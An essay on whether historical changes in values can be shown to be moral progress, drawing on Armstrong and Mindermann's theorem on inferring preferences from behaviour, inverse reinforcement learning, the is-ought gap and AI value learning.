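Armstrong's post on the same result, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes a simple agent that fits moral history fairly well. The agent presses one button until an outsider throws a switch, and then it presses a second button. An observer who knows the agent's full program can still interpret the switch in three ways. It may have overridden what the agent really wanted, as coercive brain surgery would. It may have removed a constraint that kept the agent from doing what it always wanted. Or it may have changed what the agent wants. Suppose, similarly, that television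 changed American opinion about homosexuality. It may have corrupted people's judgment or freed them from a prejudice, and a complete account of how it changed their minds would fit both descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behavior and take almost no thought to construct. Each corresponds to a familiar view of history.

| Planner and reward | The person | The society |
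|---|---|---|
| A planner that ignores the reward, with zero reward everywhere | Wants nothing and acts by rote | It was all drift |
| A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do | Whatever happened was progress |
| The same planner and reward with both signs reversed | Wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails | Whatever happened was decline |

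The match is not perfect. A society is drifting if its response process does not depend on the criterion, whatever that criterion is. Zero reward is the simplest choice. The rewards in the second and third pairs are also less constrained than a progress criterion. A reward attaches to actions, so it can favor going from A to B and later favor going back. A progress criterion cannot count both moves as progress, so "whatever happened was progress" can describe only societies that never return to an earlier value state. The general theorem does not need this restriction, because a response process that does not depend on the criterion can fit any history.

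### Where the analogy is weak

A society is not one agent. Nobody chose the fall in American disapproval of homosexuality, and part of it happened because older people died. The theorem still applies, because it needs only a rule that connects criteria to laws of change, and that rule can summarize millions of separate decisions and deaths. But the usual way around the theorem is weaker for societies. It assumes that people mostly do what serves their aims, which is reasonable for individuals because they plan, notice failures and correct them. It is much less obvious that a nation does this with respect to what is morally better.

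A deeper difference is that a person's reward, if it exists, is a fact about that person, so researchers can look for it inside the person. A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that it exists, arguing that an agent not built out of a planner and a reward has no true decomposition into the two, only useful ones. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob. Only one unlikely holding would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could examine the procedure in her head, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half.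 That would suggest that she wants money, provided we had correctly identified which part of her brain represents the chance of winning.

Examining a society in the same way would mean reading parliamentary speeches, sermons and private letters. These can show what abolitionists were aiming at, but not that it was better, unless "better" just means whatever a society aims at. If it does mean that, the criterion for progress is a fact about the society, much as a person's reward is a fact about the person. If moral standards instead hold independently of what anyone thinks, the society's archives don't contain the criterion, and studying them would help less in identifying progress than looking inside Alice's head would help in identifying her reward.

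Individual preferences are also easier to study by experiment than moral progress is. Ideally, a researcher would learn how a planner works by changing the reward and observing how behavior changes. Experimental economists come close when they pay subjects for certain choices, although they have to assume that the subjects want the money, which few would dispute. But nobody can change what is morally better and see whether opinion follows. So the problem is worse for moral history in both respects.

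### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. This matters because impossibility proofs of this kind often lose their force once we favour simplicity. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists do well by choosing a smooth one.

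They measure simplicity by *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the thing. A million zeros have a short description. A million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. Write $K(x)$ for the description length of $x$. Any compatible planner and reward contain all the information in the policy, since a few lines of code can apply one to the other. So, with a small constant $k$ for those extra lines,

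$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + k.$$

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. The degenerate pairs, however, are hardly any longer than the policy. To write down the planner that ignores its reward, we write down $\pi$ and add an instruction to return it whatever the input. If those lines also cost at most $k$, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + k \le K(p, R) + 2k,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$. So the pair in which the person wants nothing is about as simple as any pair can be. The same reasoning covers the other two.

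A sensible account of a person's wants is probably longer. Experiments have found that people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias has to specify how large the bias is for each kind of good, and how much each person would pay without it. The policy contains none of this, because it lists only what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account is longer, and support this with examples and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for inferring preferences.

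Moral progress does not depend on that conjecture, because sign reversal is enough. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Every pairing of preferences with a way of choosing actions that fits a person's behaviour has a reversed version that fits equally well and takes two more minus signs to write down. If the original describes a sensible person who pursues what they want, the reversed version describes someone who wants the opposite and reliably acts against those wants.

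Opposite accounts of history can also fit the same data. In the General Social Survey, condemnation of homosexuality rose slightly up to 1990 and then fell steeply. On one account, Americans were moving toward the truth about homosexuality, apart from a lapse before 1990; on another, they were moving away from it, apart from a recovery before 1990. The second account reverses both the criterion and people's response to it, but it is no longer than the first and implies the same survey figures.

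Other measures of simplicity do not work either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the result still holds when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring only the reward to be simple favors zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple favors the one that selects the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but admit others, such as a pair that uses one degenerate construction in half of all situations and another in the rest.

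The length of a description also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of symbols, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but that number can be as large as we like. A language could give a favorite planner and reward the one-symbol description "0" and make every rival take a billion symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as inserting a minus sign take few symbols. They acknowledge that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. Somebody who wanted simplicity to favor one view of moral history could pick a language with a short word for "toward the better" and a very long one for "toward the worse", but the preference for that view would then come from the design of the language rather than the historical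 record.

### Why ordinary induction survives "grue"

Dependence on language also arises outside the study of values, as Nelson Goodman illustrated with the word "grue". Suppose a thing is grue if it is green and was examined before 2030, or if it is blue and was not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue.

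Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. "Green" seems simpler to us because our definition of "grue" mentions a date. But imagine people who grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. They would need a date to define "green", because it means grue for things examined before 2030 and bleen for all others.

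Scientists can still test the two hypotheses against each other because they make different predictions. If a new emerald dug up in 2030 is green, the grue hypothesis is false. A defender can move the date to 2040, and no single observation refutes every version at once, but each version can be tested once its date arrives. The choice of language therefore does little lasting harm in forecasting. Someone who prefers simple hypotheses but starts from a strange language will make some additional errors. These are limited because description lengths in the two languages differ by no more than a fixed amount, and enough data will correct for the strange start.

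Two accounts with opposite criteria of progress never differ in their predictions like this. If Gallup finds next year that 70 percent of Americans accept gay relations, one account implies that Americans have resumed their progress and the other that they have resumed their decline. If the figure is 55 percent, the verdicts swap. Both accounts give the same probability to each figure, so no observation like the emerald dug up in 2030 can correct a bad starting preference between them.

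### Obvious constraints and shared judgments

Commenters on Armstrong's post thought he had made too much of the theorem. One described picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. A reward that favors stabbing fits this behavior if the planner always fails, but nobody would take it seriously. The commenter proposed a few simple constraints, such as requiring that a reward itself predict much of what people do, and argued that they would eliminate most of the absurd candidates.

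Armstrong agreed that simple constraints rule out all the odd rewards in his post, but he doubted that they would lead to the right one, because so many candidates remain. Anyone who keeps adding constraints until only a sensible reward survives, he replied, has in effect written that reward by hand. Another participant worried that even mild constraints could be false. For example, a machine might assume that people serve their own goals better than they would by acting at random. If human activity is making some catastrophe more likely in ways that nobody yet understands, the machine might then infer that people want the catastrophe.

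The commenter seems right about sandwiches. Modest assumptions about human planning narrow the possibilities a great deal, which is consistent with the theorem. Armstrong himself wrote that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not abandon it. But it is hard to find a constraint on societies that is as uncontroversial as the one about stabbing. "Societies do not systematically move away from what is right" has some appeal, but it is a linking assumption, and somebody who thinks the modern world is in moral decline will not grant it. The nearest equivalent to the sandwich constraint is probably an *anchor judgment*, a judgment, taken as given, that a particular historical change was progress or regress. Hardly anyone today would deny that the abolition of chattel slavery was progress. Taking this as given excludes every criterion on which abolition was a decline, and so excludes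 at least one of any criterion and its mirror. But it is a normative assumption, and it leaves open whether accepting divorce or gay relations is better than rejecting them.

Another objection is that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The smoker's friends, for example, will mostly accept that he really does want to quit. This agreement would be hard to explain if preferences were impossible to infer.

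Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. People who agree must therefore share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and describe the whole result as an instance of Hume's problem of deriving "ought" from "is". They also note that the agreement has limits, citing research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and a study in which some subjects changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

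This answer explains the agreement without showing that the shared assumptions are true. For individual preferences, that may be good enough. People have similar brains and needs, so an observer's assumptions about another person have a fair chance of being right, and the smoker can object if they are wrong. Agreement about history gives the assumptions less support. When nearly everyone in a society agrees that its recent changes were progress, that agreement is part of the society's latest value state. People in an earlier century also agreed with one another, and many of them would have called the same changes a disaster.

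### What becomes recoverable when the planner is known

Most practical work avoids the theorem by assuming a planner. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, with probabilities that depend on how much better they are. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$, counting everything that follows from it. The person then chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, which gives

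$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

If a customer in a café orders tea three times as often as coffee, tea is worth $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ more to her. Her mistaken coffee orders are informative because serious mistakes are rare.

Behavior still does not determine the reward. Kang sets out the exact extent of the ambiguity. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any bounded function of the situation, let $s'$ be the next situation, and let $\beta$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then the rewards $r$ and

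$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

produce identical behavior, and any two rewards that produce identical behavior differ in this way. For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.9. We can add 5 to the reward of everything the customer does in the café before she leaves, provided that we take 4.5 from the reward of walking there. A lovely café at the end of a tedious walk and a dull café at the end of a pleasant one lead to the same behavior.

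Even the assumed planner permits a version of "whatever happened was right". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of each action always reproduces the observed behavior exactly. Behavior that gives every option some chance therefore cannot refute the assumed planner. If the person makes decisions in some other way, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the person's own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that economists should not treat a learned reward as a measure of welfare unless they have grounds for interpreting it that way.

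To get a unique answer, economists often fix the reward of one action in each situation, as in the study of bus engines. Specialists disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls it a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous", because fixing the wrong value gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the data perfectly. They disagree partly because the effect depends on what the model is used for. The fixed value does not affect comparisons between policies while the environment stays the same, but it can lead to wrong predictions about what people would do in a new environment.

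A progress criterion has a simpler form than most rewards, because it scores value states alone and ignores how the society got there. Kang reports a result that a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered up to an added constant, if the agent's available actions lead to sufficiently different states. An added constant does not affect a ranking. So if we knew that a society moves toward better value states with exactly the probabilities in the formula, and if it could have moved in enough different directions, its behavior would reveal the whole progress criterion. If we assumed instead that it moves toward *worse* states with those probabilities, the same behavior would reveal the mirror criterion. The data therefore determine the criterion only once an assumption about the response process has fixed its direction.

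Weaker assumptions let an observer infer less about preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study somebody who is still finding out what is good for them. They assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best course shrinks toward zero over time. An observer can then work out which action the learner prefers in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. A learner who always chooses the same action may like it much more than the others or may like them all equally.

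The corresponding assumption about morality is that societies get things right in the long run. Even if we granted this and could tell when a society had finished learning, we would know only that its final values were best. Its values could have worsened for long periods along the way, so we still would not know whether they were better in 1950 than in 1900.

Observing different environments also becomes useful once the planner is fixed. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Comparing the moral histories of several societies could help in the same way, but only if we already knew how each society responds to what is better.

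We can move gradually between assuming a planner and assuming nothing. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines a *feasible set*, which contains every reward consistent with the behavior and the assumptions. One of its assumptions is that a person's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at most $t$. Suppose a task has ten steps and each step earns between 0 and 1. If $t$ is 0, the person must be acting optimally, and the feasible set excludes every reward under which some other policy would have done better. The set grows with $t$, and when $t$ reaches 10 it contains every reward, since nobody can fall short by more than that. For a society, $t$ would be the amount of moral failure we are prepared to allow, and that number is not in the record of the society's values.

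## Does the is-ought gap already settle the question?

The is-ought gap doesn't settle the question by itself, because Hume's point is about proof. If no "ought" follows from an "is", survey percentages alone can't prove that values improved. But most people who see progress in history don't claim to have proved it. They think the record is good evidence for it. So although Armstrong and Mindermann called their theorem an instance of Hume's problem, a reader who accepts Hume's point may still need the theorem.

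### Hume's observation and Prior's dilemma

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume wrote that every system of morality he had met began with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", then switched without warning to statements that all contained an "ought" or an "ought not". He asked for an explanation, because it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that this new relation could be deduced from others so different from it. Scholars disagree about what he meant. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there and what kind ought there be?*, cite a reading by Rachel Cohon on which Hume was explaining how people acquire moral concepts, rather than how they may argue with them afterwards.

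What philosophers now call Hume's Law holds that no consistent set of purely descriptive premises entails a substantive normative conclusion. The premises must be consistent because a contradiction entails everything, including "people ought to be kind". The conclusion must be substantive because any premise entails "either people ought to be kind or they don't have to be", which commits nobody to anything. Claims about what is better usually count as normative too, so by Hume's Law "acceptance rose from 40 to 71 percent" does not entail "American values improved".

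The logician Arthur Prior argued against Hume's Law in *The autonomy of ethics* (1960). His example starts from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because "P or Q" is true whenever P is. If this either-or sentence is normative, a normative conclusion has followed from a non-normative premise. If it is not normative, we can add the non-normative premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and the two together entail the normative conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This is still a counterexample even though one of the premises is false, because Hume's Law concerns only what follows from what.

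The same trick works on moral history. "Either Gallup's figure rose after 2001 or American values have improved" follows from Gallup's figures alone. Nobody would call it a discovery about progress, but explaining exactly why it isn't one is surprisingly hard.

### Three repairs

The philosopher Charles Pigden answered in 1989 that logic is conservative, meaning that a valid argument never puts into its conclusion anything missing from its premises. Pigden (2025), reviewing the book *Barriers to Entailment*, explains how this applies to Prior's arguments about tea. In the first argument, we could replace "ought to be shot" in the conclusion with "are hedgehogs" and the argument would still be valid. In the second, that replacement would make the argument invalid, but the words "ought to be shot" also occur in a premise. On this account there is nothing special about values, since no conclusion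 about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, either. The proof does not cover logical words such as "and" or "all", which is a weakness because some logicians treat "ought" as a logical word. Pigden has to deny that their systems are really logic.

Toomas Karmo's 1988 repair classifies a sentence as ethical or non-ethical depending on the facts. As Maitzen (1998) explains in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, an ethical standard assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence that everyone agrees is ethical. Any other sentence is ethical, in given circumstances, if it is true by one standard and false by another. Prior's either-or sentence is true by every standard because the English drink tea, so his first argument has a non-ethical conclusion. If the English gave up tea, the sentence's truth would depend on whether New Zealanders ought to be shot. The sentence would then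 be ethical, and his second argument would have an ethical premise.

Karmo concluded that no valid argument leads from true, non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. A claim is ethical, in this sense, if its truth varies with the ethical standard applied. Suppose a valid argument has true premises and an ethical conclusion, one that is true by the correct standard but false by another. Because the argument is valid, at least one premise must also be false by that other standard, so that premise is ethical too.

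This test catches normative premises that look like plain facts. "Everything Alfie says is true" is an ethical premise if Alfie has said that everyone ought to be sincere, even though it sounds like a remark about Alfie. "Whatever most Americans believed in 2022 is true" is also an ethical premise, because anyone who accepts it must accept the majority's view of same-sex relations that year, though it mentions only Americans and a date.

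Maitzen thinks the test is wrong and offers a counterexample with two premises. The first is that some ethical sentences are true. The second is that either no ethical sentence is true, or torturing babies for fun is wrong. It follows that torturing babies for fun is wrong. The argument is valid, and Maitzen argues that the second premise is not ethical, since it would still be true if there were no ethical truths. Even if he is right, the argument would not help someone who hoped to learn ethics from facts. *Is/Ought Fallacy* (2018) describes a view on which inferences like this may be valid but cannot justify anyone's moral beliefs, because nobody would be justified in believing the premises. A historian could write "either no moral claim is true or abolition was progress", but apart from nihilism, it is hard to think of a reason to believe this that is not already a reason to think abolition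 was progress.

Gillian Russell's *Barriers to entailment* (2023) offers the most general repair, treating Hume's Law as one of five similar barriers. For example, facts about particular things do not entail generalizations, and facts about the past do not entail facts about the future. In each case, some change could make the conclusion false while leaving the premises true. Adding a spy who stayed in England makes "all the spies fled to Russia" false but leaves "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" true.

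For Hume's Law, the change is a change of norms. Russell's paper *How to Prove Hume's Law* uses models that contain a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a smaller set of "superb" worlds. "It ought to be that $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ is true in every superb world. To shift the norms is to choose different superb worlds and leave everything else alone. A sentence, or a set of sentences, is normative if some shift can turn it from true to false. Otherwise it is descriptive. If the premises $\Gamma$ are descriptive and the conclusion $\varphi$ is normative, then

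$$\Gamma \nvDash \varphi \quad \text{unless every shift of every model of } \Gamma \text{ makes } \varphi \text{ true},$$

where $\nvDash$ means "does not entail". The proof takes three steps. If the exception does not apply, some model makes the premises true and has a shift that makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, which means that the argument is invalid.

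Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because the either-or sentence stays true under any change of norms as long as the English drink tea. His second argument has normative premises, because if tea-drinking is uncommon, the either-or sentence becomes false when we switch to norms that permit New Zealanders to live. The exception also covers arguments such as "nobody can do this, so nobody ought to". Vranas (2010) objected to an earlier version of the theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". That inference is valid in Russell's models, but only because anything true in every world is true in the superb worlds, whichever those are.

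The exception also occurs in moral history. Let each model pair a trajectory with a progress criterion, so that shifting the norms means choosing another criterion. If a society's values went from A to B and back to A, they did not improve at every step. This conclusion about progress follows from purely descriptive premises because no criterion could make it false for that trajectory. By contrast, the mirror criterion always makes "values improved at every step" false. Russell's theorem doesn't identify which conclusions fall under the exception, but the fitting result does so for trajectories.

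Hume's Law implies only that some normative premise is necessary to conclude that values improved. The definition of identifiability has a similar structure, since shifting the norms produces two models that agree on every observation but disagree about whether values improved. But identifiability is relative to assumptions, which may include normative ones, so we can also use it to work out how much a particular assumption would let us infer from the data.

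### From proof to evidence

Russell argues that Hume's Law is as secure as the barrier between past and future. Magnus and Mandle reply that scientists often and rightly draw conclusions about the future from past observations, although these conclusions do not follow deductively. Downey's bet that Gallup's figure would rebound rested on a reasonable inference of this kind, even though he lost. So although "values improved" cannot be validly deduced from a trajectory, the trajectory may still be evidence of improvement.

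An inductive version of Hume's Law would have to claim more. Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, states one: there is no reasonable inference, deductive or otherwise, from entirely non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. In terms of probability, this would mean that

$$p(c \mid D) = p(c)$$

for every progress criterion $c$ and all descriptive data $D$. The flat-likelihood argument reached this equation by assuming that the correct criterion has no effect on how values change and that a person's beliefs about the two are independent. Hume's Law implies neither. It is perfectly consistent to believe that opinion tends to move toward what is right, and for somebody who believes this, a trajectory is evidence.

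The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, whose explanation of the gap Väyrynen discusses, thinks that moral conclusions rest on evidence plus background beliefs, some of them moral. He sees nothing unusual in this. A physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber concludes that a proton went by, but the trail supports this only together with a good deal of theory, some of it about particles nobody can see. We also rely on background beliefs when we infer people's feelings from their behavior. Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, argues that every empirical inference depends on background probabilities that observation cannot justify. If so, refusing all such assumptions would rule out physics along with moral history.

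Physicists can test the background theory they use to interpret a trail, because it also predicts other trails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. No survey result could support "later values tend to be better" in this way, because "later values tend to be worse" predicts the same figures when paired with a criterion that reverses which values count as better.

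Magnus and Mandle suggest that whether there is a gap depends on how we choose to write our arguments down. Chemists infer the melting point of all bismuth from one sample, but they would not generalize this way about wax. The philosopher of science John Norton would add a premise that bismuth is an element, so all samples are alike. Ingo Brigandt, also a philosopher of science, would instead use a rule of inference that comes with understanding the word "bismuth". The conclusion and the risk of error are the same either way. In the moral case, a woman who sees Nate about to step into an open pit may infer that she ought to warn him. We can say that she relied on an unstated premise about warning people, or that she followed a rule that leads directly from the fact to the duty, in which case she got from an "is" to an "ought" with no normative premise.

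This seems a fair description of how people reason, but the reasoning still depends on a normative assumption. A rule that leads from "the society legalized divorce" to "its values improved" has the same effect as a premise that accepting divorce is better, and anyone who rejects the premise will reject the rule. Magnus and Mandle accept that spelling out the reasons can be valuable in contentious cases, and nearly all disputes about moral progress are contentious.

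Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes an inductive argument meant to start from non-moral evidence alone. One measures how often a way of forming beliefs gets non-moral questions right, then expects the same success rate from the moral beliefs it produces. Similarly, astronomers could check a telescope against distant ships but not against the moons of Jupiter, and they trusted it about the moons too. In 1676 this trust allowed Ole Rømer to estimate the speed of light to within 30 percent.

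Sinhababu's moral example concerns large numbers. People often put a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line. In another experiment, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Sinhababu suggests that the same faulty way of handling large numbers causes both results, which would make our moral judgments about very large harms unreliable.

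The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a process is as reliable about right and wrong as it is about other things. Sinhababu defends this as ordinary induction but admits that it could conceivably fail for moral beliefs in particular. Spacecraft eventually confirmed what telescopes had shown, but nobody has an independent way to check moral beliefs, so observation alone cannot establish the assumption. Because it concerns which process to trust about what is better, it is a normative assumption, although a fairly weak one. The argument also requires evidence about how people came to hold their beliefs, which percentages do not provide.

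### Why naturalism survives the gap

Ethical naturalists think that goodness is a natural property that the sciences can study. If goodness were the same thing as well-being, for example, a record of rising well-being would be a record of things getting better. Hume's Law does not refute this view, because two things can be identical even when statements about one do not logically entail statements about the other. Water is H₂O, but "the glass contains H₂O" does not logically entail "the glass contains water", because the two terms differ in meaning. People knew about water long before they knew its composition.

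G. E. Moore argued that goodness cannot be a natural property because, for any natural property, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, replies that two terms can refer to the same property without being synonyms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Sturgeon and some other naturalists also hold that moral properties are natural but cannot be reduced to anything else.

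Pigden agrees that the gap gives no support to the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. Facts about the past do not entail facts about the future, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future. *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism* (Tisthammer, 2026) does argue from the difference between "is" and "ought" that moral obligation is not wholly natural. But the argument also needs the premise that "ought" in ordinary moral talk means something more than any description. A naturalist can reject this premise or propose a revised meaning for "ought".

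Even if naturalism is true, we would still have to find out which natural property goodness is. Chemists could analyze water because they had samples that everyone agreed were water. To analyze goodness the same way, we would need agreed samples of changes for the better. These would be anchor judgments, unless the way people use the word "good" fixes what it refers to, as some naturalists hold. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a paper about giving AI systems human values, observes that if moral facts exist, the is-ought gap comes back as a problem about knowledge. Realists disagree about what the moral facts are, and we would have to know whether a record of human behavior reflected those facts or only our biases.

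### Values in the data

One might question the assumption so far that the data are purely descriptive. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew attention to "thick" concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling a punishment cruel both describes and condemns it. Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" to argue that facts and values cannot be neatly separated. If historical data contain such words, it may seem that we can infer moral progress from "cruelty declined" without an extra premise.

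Magnus and Mandle discuss a similar argument John Searle made in 1964. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars," and therefore Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. Searle thought the meaning of "promise" justifies this inference. But the inference holds only if other things are equal, since Jones would owe nothing if he and Smith were acting in a play.

Suppose historians code two centuries of court records for cruel punishments using a strict rule, such as counting a punishment as cruel if it breaks the skin. "Cruelty fell from 60 to 10 percent" then means only that a smaller share of punishments broke the skin. An admirer of flogging could accept both numbers without calling the change progress.

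Alternatively, the team could ask coders to use the word "cruel" as they normally would. "The coders called 60 percent of the punishments cruel" is then a fact about the coders, and it stays true under any shift of norms. But if "60 percent of the punishments were cruel" condemns the punishments, it is already a normative premise by Russell's test. We can infer it from the first statement only if we assume that these coders are good judges of cruelty. Coders from 1700 would probably have produced quite different numbers from the same court records. Thick words therefore leave the gap open and move the normative assumption into the measurement, where readers are less likely to notice it.

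A follower of Putnam might reply that a rule about broken skin misses the point of the word "cruel", and that nobody could apply it to new cases without understanding what is bad about cruelty. This may well be true, and it would mean that a purely descriptive record leaves out something important about the past. But a record that includes the word "cruel" would still contain normative assumptions.

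Labels can have the same effect even when the data are neutral. One researcher can describe the fall in the share of Americans who call homosexuality "always wrong" as rising tolerance, while another can describe it as rising permissiveness. The choice of what to record also affects whether a change looks like progress. In the invented society with two traits, a person who valued both equally saw a decline in the last step. If researchers had recorded only divorce, the same person would have seen improvement at every step.

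Spizzirri adds that the meaning of a value word can split. Engineers might train an AI system to be "transparent" at a time when that means giving clear explanations. If the system later gives clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, people have to decide whether they cared about clarity or accuracy. Historians who trace a word such as "consent" across several centuries face the same kind of decision, and the old texts may not settle it.

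### The gap in value learning

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to Hume by treating a person's behavior as the "is" and the reward as the "ought". In terms of probability, the likelihood of a policy $\pi$ given a reward $R$ is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

where the sum runs over all planners $p$. The likelihood is undefined until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the prior probability of each way of turning wants into actions. Observation of the person's behavior cannot supply it.

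The comparison with Hume is a little loose. If people have rewards at all, "the smoker wants to quit" describes the smoker, just as Tisthammer's example, "Sally believes that people ought to be kind", describes Sally. Inferring wants from behavior is closer to inferring pain from a wince. Hume's gap comes one step later, when an engineer concludes that a machine *ought* to help the smoker quit. That step is small for the smoker but much larger for a society, because even a perfect account of what Americans wanted in 1990 and in 2022 would not settle whether the change was for the better.

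Spizzirri applies the is-ought gap to all the main methods of teaching values to AI systems. Many of these methods rely on people choosing the better of two outputs. Someone may pick A over B out of deep commitment, on a whim, or because they misunderstood the options, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri claims that no amount of behavioral data would resolve this ambiguity.

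The is-ought gap does not settle the whole question, because people's choices are ambiguous in two ways. First, a choice may reflect a commitment or a whim. More data can help us tell which, since we can ask again next week or explain the options more clearly. Second, even a stable, well-informed choice may not be the right one, and more data cannot show whether it is. Only this second ambiguity is an instance of the is-ought gap.

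One could reply to Spizzirri by assuming a normative framework and using data to fill in the details. Researchers do this with *assistance games*, which model a person as having a utility function. The machine is uncertain what that function is and learns about it by interacting with the person. Spizzirri answers that this moves the is-ought gap without bridging it, because assuming that human values form a utility function is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice".

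The first half of this answer seems right. The data did not justify the framework, and somebody who rejects the framework has no reason to accept the results. But moving the gap into a stated assumption can still be worthwhile. If we assume that a café customer chooses better drinks more often, we can infer from her orders how much more she values tea than coffee. Any disagreement is then about that one assumption rather than everything she values, and others can examine, weaken or replace it.

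The second half conflates the empirical claim that a person's choices fit a utility function with the normative claim that this function should guide a machine. Economists test the empirical claim by looking for cycles in purchases. Spizzirri also argues that the framework is false, citing Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, some value states may be neither better nor worse than others, and some historical changes would be neither progress nor regress. This is a serious objection to utility functions, but it does not come from the is-ought gap.

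Spizzirri's remarks about updating apply to value trajectories. Engineers could keep retraining a system as people's preferences change, but data do not show what is right merely because they are newer. Spizzirri recommends a system that keeps developing its values, and its ways of understanding them, through contact with the people it affects, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Even if somebody did, we would need a reason to think that this kind of development makes values better and not just different. By Spizzirri's argument, a record of how the system's values had changed could not provide that reason.

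## What can trajectory data show without any normative assumption?

Without assuming anything about what is better, we can use trajectory data to find out whether values have moved in a consistent direction, what predicts that direction and whether different societies share it. Many people mistakenly judge the past by how far it was from present values, which treats present values as the right answer. By that measure, the end of slavery, votes for women and the disappearance of cat-burning as a popular entertainment all count as progress, and history looks like steady improvement.

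### Why history seems to lead up to the present

As *Whither Moral Progress?* points out, history would look much the same by this measure if values had changed at random. Suppose that acceptance of some practice follows a *random walk*: between one survey and the next it rises or falls by chance, regardless of what it did before. Let $X_t$ be the level of acceptance at survey $t$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each step. The gap between an early survey and the latest one, $T$, is the sum of the $T-t$ steps in between. The variances of independent steps add up, so

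$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X_T - X_t)^2\right] = (T-t)\,\sigma^2.$$

The expected squared distance from the present therefore falls by $\sigma^2$ at every survey until it reaches zero today. If a typical step is 2 percentage points, acceptance was typically about 10 points from its present level 25 surveys ago, 8 points 16 surveys ago and 2 points at the previous survey. Values even seem to approach the present faster and faster, since the first 2 points take nine surveys and the last 2 take one. (The formula is only approximate for percentages, which cannot wander below 0 or above 100.)

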